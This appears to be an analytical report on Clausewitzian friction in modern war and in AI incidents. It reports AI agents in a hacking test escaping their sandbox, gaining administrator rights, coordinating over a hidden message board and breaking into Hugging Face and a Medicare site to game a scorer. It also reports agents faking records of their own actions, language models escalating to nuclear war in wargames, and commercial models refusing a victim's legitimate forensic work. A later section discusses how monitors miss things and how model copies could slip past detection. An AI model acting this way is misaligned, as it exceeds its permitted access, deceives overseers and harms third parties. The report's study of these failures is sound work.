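*Clausewitzian Future* (Lonsdale, 2001) describes a bold 1990s forecast by the American analyst Martin Libicki of a "mesh", a network of sensors so dense that no crewed vehicle could escape it. In its most extreme form, which Libicki called fire-ant warfare, swarms of small sensors would guide small projectiles or become projectiles themselves. He expected that by 2015 "visibility is even more likely to equal death on the battlefield." The date was too early, but the forecast now looks rather good. In Ukraine, cheap drones watch much of the front, and other drones attack what they find.

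Soldiers and analysts often call the result a transparent battlefield, but Herzog argues that new technologies transform the fog of war without lifting it. His evidence ranges from hypersonic missiles to commercial drones and open-source intelligence (Herzog, 2024, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*).

This is partly because armies adapt. Troops who know that a drone may be overhead spread out, dig in, put up decoys and jam radio signals, so a field that looks empty on a screen may still hold defenders. Ukraine's move into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 surprised the Russian command, although both armies had drones and satellite pictures. Drones can show that troops are near a border without showing whether they plan to defend it or cross it.

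Maintaining this picture also takes a steady supply of drones. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) repeats a British estimate from 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Russia and Ukraine have since built far more drones, so the figure is dated, but it shows that an army has to keep fighting to see the battlefield.

Watts's account of JTIDS lacks a test in which both sides have the new equipment, and the war in Ukraine comes close to one. A new drone or jammer tends to give one side an advantage only until the other copies or counters it. But both armies now find it harder to mass tanks near the front unseen, so at least one kind of surprise has become rarer for both. This counts against Watts's suggestion that technology only changes the difference in friction between opponents.

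Other kinds of friction have grown. A supply run or the evacuation of a wounded soldier is more dangerous and exhausting when a drone can follow every vehicle on the road. In Clausewitz's terms, the armies have better information about each other's visible movements but face more danger and physical effort. Without a measure of total friction, we can't tell whether it has fallen. But the war does support the claim that sensors can thin the fog locally, and it suggests that shifting the fog to the enemy works best against an opponent who is slow to adapt, as Iraq was in 1991.

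### A prediction is not a decision

Sensors now collect more pictures than people can examine, and armies want AI to sort them. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay, treats AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using the data one has to fill in data one lacks. AI might predict whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher, but deciding whether to fire also requires judgement about how bad it would be to miss a launcher or to hit a bus. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this judgement becomes more important as prediction gets easier.

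An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The operator can set the software to flag vehicles loosely or strictly. The loose setting finds 95% of the launchers but also flags 2% of the other vehicles. The strict setting finds only 70% but flags just 0.2% of the others. The last column shows what happens if the enemy adds 100 decoys that the software flags as often as real launchers.

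| Setting | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share with 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 198 | 32% | 24% |
| Strict | 70 | 20 | 78% | 44% |

At the setting that finds 95% of the launchers, two out of three flags are wrong because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to one. The strict setting's flags are right far more often, but it misses 30 launchers. More computing power can improve the results in both rows of the table, but someone still has to decide how many wrongly flagged vehicles to accept for each additional launcher found. If officers approve the flags too quickly to check them, whoever chose the setting has already made much of that judgement.

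The decoys hurt the strict setting more, because its few false alarms were the reason to trust it. Deceiving sensors was already a problem in the Vietnam War, when US forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos to attack North Vietnamese supply lines. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the project mildly successful at best and easily spoofed. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect opponents to attack the data that AI depends on. They think automation works best where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, as in some supply and administrative work, and worst where an enemy is changing both.

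Soldiers also worry about speed. The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), an edition partly about AI and command, warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk." A commander who receives good predictions sooner can use the extra time to think, but if the enemy has similar software, both sides may feel obliged to act sooner instead.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

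Machines might also advise the people who make the most important decisions. To see how they would reason, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both players moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

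Payne deliberately added some fog to the simulation. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves between the two players, so a chance of roughly 6% per move would be enough to produce that share, by the same arithmetic as in the thirty-step plan.

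GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. Payne's main text says that the model chose lesser nuclear actions, scored at 725 and 950, and that accidents raised both to all-out war, scored at 1,000. But some of his footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. If the main text is right, the accidents led to all-out war partly because the model had already escalated so far.

Payne wrote these accidents into the rules, so they can show how the models handle friction but not whether friction would arise without the accidents. The models' forecasting errors are better evidence on that question. In games without a deadline, the forecasts were fairly good. They missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. In games with a deadline, some forecasts were badly wrong. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns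 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 went further by threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and won.

Gemini made a similar mistake. It noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Payne concludes that "accurate intelligence did not inevitably produce accurate predictions". The models had seen the warning signs, but their opponent's past moves were a poor guide to what it would do once it faced certain defeat. McMaster's commander with a perfect map would have the same difficulty predicting an enemy's next move.

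According to the library abstract of *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, friction will remain part of warfare as long as humans are involved. Payne's games suggest that it would persist without them. The players were AI models, which could not be frightened or tired, yet they misread one another, sometimes because one model assumed that its opponent reasoned as it did. But the models had learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits of thought from it.

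The study is small, and its deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The companies have since released newer models. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes AI will clear the fog, because a model's behaviour can be hard to predict. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline but in every game with one, so a staff that had tested it only without deadlines would have expected a cautious adviser.

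## Where did friction appear in the AI incidents of 2026?

The accidents AI companies had in 2026 were real, unlike those in Payne's nuclear games, and the records show part of what people knew at each stage and what they did about it.

The fullest record comes from OpenAI. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. These agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

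OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave an outside account of what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Six weeks of warnings

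The sandbox relied on Artifactory, an internal store from which agents could fetch software packages. OpenAI assumed that agents could use it only for this. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, which gives times in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, one team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board |
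| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory is down after heavy use by agents | Responders discover that someone has had administrator rights and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs | The leaders who handled the 5 July incident do not know about the message board |
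| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents | The next day OpenAI asks whether the attack has affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |
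| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen both kinds of isolation fail more than six weeks before the break-in. The message board began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a note asking other agents for it.

The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise in hindsight, but a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed harmless. The on-call staff in effect followed Clausewitz's advice to stick to a first opinion when in doubt, but the agents had gained administrator rights the day before.

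The failure on 5 July was in communication. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about it. They treated the problem as a security flaw, closed the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the board but did not change the agents' tendency to look for one another. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt service going online.

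OpenAI also had automated monitors that read the reasoning models write out as they work. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company made it after studying what the agents had done.

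OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter post of the same day says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the attack ended. The company knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model it was or whose. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The two companies were in touch for about three days before either realised that OpenAI's models were behind the attack.

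OpenAI found out about the break-in at Hugging Face while investigating a separate attack. Agents had attacked OpenAI's own network, which prompted the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files they recovered and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had used them, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair.

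Each company had facts the other needed, but they had no routine for comparing them. Luck also helped, because the alert that began the inquiry would not have sounded if the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that week. The server name might still have led Hugging Face to the same answer eventually.

Once the companies compared their evidence, the work went quickly. They made the connection on the day OpenAI asked about the credentials, and OpenAI announced it the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that the agents had used for messages.

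Hugging Face had been quick as well. Its AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and it used language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it would normally have expected to take days. But the commercial models it tried first refused the work, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It switched to an open model on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident. The filters were a sensible precaution, but they hindered the victim, and nobody had tested them in an emergency.

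The break-in also spread over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day.

### Early mistakes about the attack

OpenAI's first public account had errors that its staff could hardly have avoided so early. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that one of the models was "pre-release" and that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The error about the motive took longer to correct. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

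The company was also unsure what was still running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models. They later found another version in use and stopped it on 29 July.

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted details sooner. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack, saying the company was still investigating. The next day, the company promised a report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). The errors in its first statement partly justify this caution, but it could have published its timeline of alerts and decisions before it had determined what motivated the agents.

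The agents also acted on a false belief. Within hours of setting up their board, they worked out how to produce the answer the test asked for. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

The agents also got in one another's way. About 1,200 used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work and asked others to wait, but some ignored these requests and blocked others' progress. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The message board is better evidence than Payne's games that friction can arise among machines, because nobody designed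 the situation to produce misunderstandings.

The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the record of some of their own actions, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

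OpenAI set the scope of the outside inquiry, which excluded how the company had handled the incident. The account of who knew what inside the company, which matters most here, therefore comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they marked.

### A warning in a public mailbox

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found one in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in UTC), an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

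Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that. The news thus took about 92 days:

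- up to 54 days before OpenAI had noticed and recorded the breach
- at least 29 days before it told the agency
- nine days to climb from the agency to the prime minister's office

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an address where the public can report security problems, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the mailbox. They began validating the report after the weekend, on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

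The delay did not require anyone at the agency to act unreasonably. The message's address and subject suggested a routine tip about a flaw, and the staff treated it as one. The message was unusual because an AI company's own agent had already exploited the flaw, which affected officials well beyond the agency's technical staff.

OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the deputy prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach. Either Altman already knew and the company did not use a much faster route than a public mailbox, or he did not know because the news was also moving slowly inside OpenAI.

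OpenAI's explanation covers only part of the delay. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in October that the search had involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). That much data is a good reason for not finding the breach until August, but not for waiting another four weeks once the security team had written it up. Lehane admitted that OpenAI should have been much faster.

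He also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know immediately. OpenAI promised Singapore that it would give notice once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it didn't commit to a deadline, so the company still decides how much confidence is enough. A deadline would force it to send some false alarms, but a government that prefers false alarms to a three-month delay has reason to set a deadline.

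### Other laboratories, and a model that was hard to measure

Tests at Anthropic and Google also reached real systems, as OpenAI's had. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September Google confirmed an incident from May. These delays of about three and four months are close to the delay in the Medicare case. The dates alone don't show how much of each delay the company spent unaware of the incident and how much it spent deciding what to say.

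A misconfigured evaluation is also a simple example of friction in the narrow sense. Its designers decide what an agent may access, somebody sets up the computers differently, and everyone who has seen only the design believes the test is safe.

Even with a correct setup, a laboratory can't decide how strong a sandbox must be without knowing what its model can do. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

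The three figures depend on what METR counts as success, so more careful timing would not make them agree. That choice depends on the estimate's purpose, and making it is what Goldfarb and Lindsay meant by judgement. An employer who wants honest work has little use for an estimate that counts cheating as success. But a sandbox has to contain a model that cheats, so its designers should worry more about the higher figures.

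### Pauses and a change of default

OpenAI first responded in July by stopping the tests. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It then paused one kind of training for the models it meant to release. By 26 August some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August.

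On 20 September an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet controls. The company stopped that run and then announced a wider pause. A few days after the Medicare breach became public, it also postponed the release of a new model, citing safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's reporting.

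The pauses gave staff time to repair controls and look for other failures, much as a spare column or a repeated step gives a military plan slack. The September incident shows that the repairs had not removed the problem, but it doesn't show how many other escapes they prevented.

OpenAI's new rule for handling alerts may matter more than any single pause. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

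On 27 June the staff had needed a reason to stop the test, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The rule would spare a tired person on call some of the judgement that Clausewitz thought so hard to exercise under pressure. It would also be quick enough for an attack like the one on 11 July, when about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents first stealing data from a Hugging Face server and first running a command on one.

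Most alarms about a rare event are likely to be false, as with the software that flagged missile launchers. Staff who have wrongly halted twenty experiments may then be too quick to dismiss the next alarm.

### What Australia has decided

An Australian parliamentary committee sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). OpenAI had apologised to the committee earlier that month and said it would support compulsory reporting.

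A separate review by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. It published the recommendations but not the findings, so the review's account of who was at fault is still not public.

News reports from that day disagree about what the government decided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes wording that supports the second account, under which the government need only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The prime minister spoke of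 mandatory reporting, so he may intend to go further than the text requires.

HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That protection could shorten delays like the one between August and September, if fear of punishment helped cause them.

### How much of this was friction?

Watts's three basic sources of friction (human limits, scattered information and nonlinearity) cover many of these difficulties. The sorting below is this report's own.

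| Difficulty | Source it fits best |
|---|---|
| On-call staff judged on 27 June that the test could go on | Human limits |
| Three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves | Human limits |
| Leaders did not know on 5 July what their colleagues had found in June | Scattered information |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence | Scattered information |
| The email about Medicare took nine days to reach the prime minister's office | Scattered information |
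| A request for help grew into a message board with about 1,200 users | Nonlinearity |

The last entry needs a qualification. The July board did grow by feedback, because each agent that joined made it more useful to the next, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours. But after OpenAI wiped that board, other agents built a new one within days. A slightly different start would therefore probably have led to much the same outcome, unlike in the battles in RAND's model.

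Several causes of the incidents don't belong in the table because they were choices that anyone reviewing the plan could have questioned beforehand, and some would ordinarily be called negligence. OpenAI gave many workloads the same password to Artifactory, so once one agent discovered a flaw, the others could use it too. It also turned off safeguards that it used in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, and it did not run its monitors on a hacking test.

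The restart on 7 July is a borderline case between friction and a bad plan. Friction is a possible explanation by the test applied to the Gulf War, because a sandbox without hidden flaws would have contained the agents. But people at OpenAI had seen the sandbox's isolation fail in May and again in June. The leaders may not have known this, but it was part of their job to set up a system for reporting such failures to them.

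Deliberate silence is not friction either, though it creates fog for everyone outside, even when the people who chose it know what happened. The public record doesn't show that OpenAI decided to hide the Medicare breach, and slow internal procedures could account for the four weeks in August and September. Altman conceded "problems with protocols", according to Știrile ProTV. The Australian messages show that officials also cared about timing, since some worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

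The agents spent days searching the sandbox for weak points, so their behaviour fits Clausewitz's account of the opponent better than it fits any of Watts's three sources of friction. OpenAI had planned for a test subject that might misbehave. The agents acted more like an adversary, although they had no quarrel with the company and were only trying to pass a test.

### Incidents that nobody hears about

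All of these cases became public because people detected and disclosed them. OpenAI looked for the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face attack, in a review that covered billions of agent runs. Another company may have no known incidents because it hasn't searched its records this way.

The successes are even harder to count. If an engineer notices a strange alert, stops a test and quickly fixes the fault, no newspaper reports it. A handful of known failures therefore cannot show how often AI companies lose control of their tests, or whether they are getting better at responding. Nor can they show how the same people would act under heavier pressure. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach minor, and nobody had to make a decision about it while in physical danger.

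Comparisons between companies are unreliable because some disclose much more about their incidents than others. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of an incident like the one in July could take weeks or months, and that few companies have an incentive to pay for one and publish it. OpenAI's technical report runs to 38 pages, and a company that described a similar failure in two paragraphs would appear to have had much less friction.

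## Should comparable friction be expected in a larger AI crisis?

The people who handled the incidents of 2026 worked under fairly light pressure, because nobody's life depended on their next decision. A larger AI crisis could last for days or months and threaten serious harm. No such crisis has happened yet, so any forecast has to rely on exercises and comparisons with other emergencies.

### Three kinds of crisis

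In an AI crisis caused by an accident, responders would have no opponent. For example, a company might send a faulty update to agents that hospitals and power companies use, and the agents might all start failing within an hour. Everyone involved would want the same outcome. Friction could still do great harm, but it would come only from circumstances and from the responders' own organisations. The frictional differential does not apply to a single side, so the total amount of friction matters instead.

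In a contest, states or companies work against one another, hide what they can do and react to each other's moves, as in war. A government might learn that a rival is close to finishing a much stronger model, and then have to choose between sabotaging the project, speeding up its own and negotiating. The difference in friction between the two sides affects who gains, but friction can also push both into a fight that neither wanted.

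A hostile system acts against its own operators and looks for weak points, as an enemy would. It may also have access to the equipment responders use to track it. An army would have a similar problem if the enemy could rewrite the reports from the army's scouts.

Responders may not know at first which kind of crisis they are in. If hospital computers fail across a country, the cause could be a bug, a foreign attack or an out-of-control AI agent. In an accident, it is usually best to share everything quickly with everyone affected, but that could be a serious mistake if an opponent is listening.

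### Reasons to expect friction

Clausewitz thought only habit could make people reliable under pressure, and nobody is used to handling AI crises. Officials may have dealt with epidemics or cyberattacks, but they would still be novices at judging what an AI system might do next.

Leaders would also get tired. Ann-Maree Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer reported in 2000 that people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. A crisis lasting several days would keep leaders awake longer than that unless they worked in shifts, and shifts require more than one person with the authority to decide.

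Knowledge would be split among organisations with reasons to keep it to themselves. A laboratory knows its own model, network owners know what has happened on their machines, and intelligence agencies know something about rival states. A laboratory may fear being sued or helping a competitor, and an agency must protect its sources. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis games in which players noted that the US government would depend on network owners for information about an AI system's behaviour. It might also need the laboratories' experts to interpret that information.

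Rival states find it even harder to share what they know. American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser during the talks, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Washington proposes limits on a capability. In a crisis, a rival might treat a true warning with the same suspicion.

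AI systems also give responders reason to doubt their own tools. A general in Clausewitz's time could distrust a scout, but he knew roughly what his cannon could do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may behave differently in tests than in use. It also reports no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. If a company uses one language model to monitor another and the monitor reports no problems, there may be none, or the monitor may have missed them. A second monitor based on the same model would probably miss the same things, so its agreement would add little evidence. Clausewitz's inexperienced officer faced much the same problem when reports seemed to confirm one another.

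Agents that react to one another can also make a small disturbance much larger. The best-documented example involves ordinary trading software. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order reached a volatile US market for stock-index futures. The two US market regulators found that high-frequency trading programs then began buying and reselling the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Prices fell steeply within minutes, then began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

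In the 2010 crash, each program could follow its instructions and still add to the fall. In a forecast, RAND (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of economies that rely on autonomous agents, and counts contagion among their costs. The crash shows that agents can amplify an error faster than a person could intervene, but not how often they will.

### Reasons to expect less of it than in war

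An AI crisis could involve less friction than a war because only a few companies train the most capable models. If five laboratories and three governments had to coordinate, there would be 28 pairs among them, and the people in charge could get to know one another in advance. The friction Clausewitz described came from armies of many thousands. The advantage of small numbers lasts only while the problem stays inside a laboratory. Players in RAND's games wanted to switch off infected robots and control systems across the United States, which would have required help from many manufacturers and operators, some of them abroad.

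Messages now arrive instantly, so a commander no longer loses hours because a horse goes lame. But someone still has to read the message and understand why it matters. The warning about Medicare, for example, sat in a mailbox for almost 36 hours.

Complete logs are probably the greatest advantage. A historian of Jena has to rely on memoirs and scattered orders, whereas a computer can record every command an agent runs. AI tools can also go through the record much faster than people can, as Hugging Face found in July. Logs help most in an accident, because a hostile system may tamper with them. Even an accurate log shows what a system did more reliably than why it did it.

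Most decision-makers would be in no physical danger, and much of what Clausewitz wrote about shellfire would therefore not apply to them. But a minister deciding whether to disconnect a city's water controls would still feel responsible for other people's lives, as Clausewitz's commander did even when out of range of the guns. There would probably be less panic than on a battlefield, but judgement would not necessarily be better.

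AI advisers could sort reports and draft options around the clock. They would be most useful in an accident unrelated to them. If the fault lay in a widely used model, an adviser built on that model might share it. In a contest, an adviser that is cautious in tests may behave differently under a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games.

With these advantages, an accident confined to one laboratory could involve far less friction than a battle. The advantages are much weaker in a contest, where the parties hide information on purpose, and against a hostile system that has already spread.

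### Does friction favour the software?

Software does not get tired or frightened, and copies of it can work all weekend while responders sleep. If the difference in friction between the two sides decides contests, as Watts believes, this puts people at a serious disadvantage.

But a hostile system would face friction too. It needs computers, electricity, network access and passwords, and people control most of these. It also has to act on uncertain information. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so because they misjudged how the test would score them. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools one copy may fool them all.

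A hostile system's plan also has many steps. Suppose it must take 20 steps to escape, and each has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, regardless of the others. The chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If ten copies try separately, the chance that at least one escapes unnoticed is about 99%, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in 20,000.

Having more copies therefore helps the software mainly if responders treat each alarm as a separate event. If they search for every copy after the first alarm, extra copies make the system easier to catch. But the calculation assumes that each copy's chance of being detected is independent of the others'. If the copies share a method that the monitors cannot see, all ten may pass unnoticed.

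Responders can also switch the hardware off, which does less harm if they act early. At first, they may need to stop only one company's experiment. Once a system is running on machines that also control hospitals and power stations, switching those machines off harms the people responders are trying to protect. A hostile system would therefore be most vulnerable early on, when responders are least likely to know that they face one.

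### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained such failures differently. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He argued that systems with two features will eventually have a major accident, even if their staff are competent and careful. The first feature is complex interaction, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to interrupt the sequence.

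At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp on the control panel went out when the signal to close was sent, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also read another instrument as showing too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone shut a second valve.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory against a more hopeful one, high reliability theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, keep backups, train hard and learn from mistakes. He chose to study the US nuclear forces, which had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so high reliability theory should have held there if it held anywhere.

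Sagan found many near-accidents. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired, and raised the sabotage alarm. Linked alarms went off at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

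Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better than high reliability theory did. He also found that organisations learn poorly from near-accidents, because people who might be blamed have a reason to hide what happened. But no American weapon caused an accidental nuclear explosion and no accidental war began. A defender of high reliability theory can credit the safeguards for this, though the record does not show how much was luck.

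The two explanations overlap, since misleading instruments and bad luck have a place in both. They differ in what they predict:

| | Clausewitz | Perrow |
|---|---|---|
| Where failures are most likely | Wherever people act amid danger and uncertainty, even at simple tasks | In complex, tightly coupled systems, even with calm and rested staff |
| Value of experience | High, because habit steadies judgement | Limited, because the next combination of faults may be new to everyone |
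| Effect of extra safeguards | Reserves help a commander absorb surprises | Extra devices can interact in new ways, as the alarms did in 1962 |
| How to reduce the danger | Train people | Simplify the system, loosen its links or abandon it |

The Hugging Face incident partly supports Perrow. A store for software packages unexpectedly became both a way onto the internet and a message board, which is the sort of interaction he had in mind. But the coupling was loose, because OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks between the first signs and the break-in and could have stopped the test without losing much. Clausewitz's friction in the narrow sense better explains why they did not use that time.

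Perrow's account is more useful for fast failures among interacting agents, such as a repeat of the 2010 crash across many industries, because even a well-trained official can do little in 14 seconds. Clausewitz helps more when there are warnings and time to act on them, or when an opponent is adapting, since Perrow describes accidents in which no one is trying to exploit the operators' mistakes.

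### What officials did in simulated crises

The most detailed evidence on how people might respond comes from RAND's crisis games. Smith and colleagues ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. Each game lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the same game, and the other 33 were analysts.

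When the first turn begins, a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

In all four games, the players' choices depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise quickly to keep it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system had attacked, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both. They also favoured more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether further attacks were coming.

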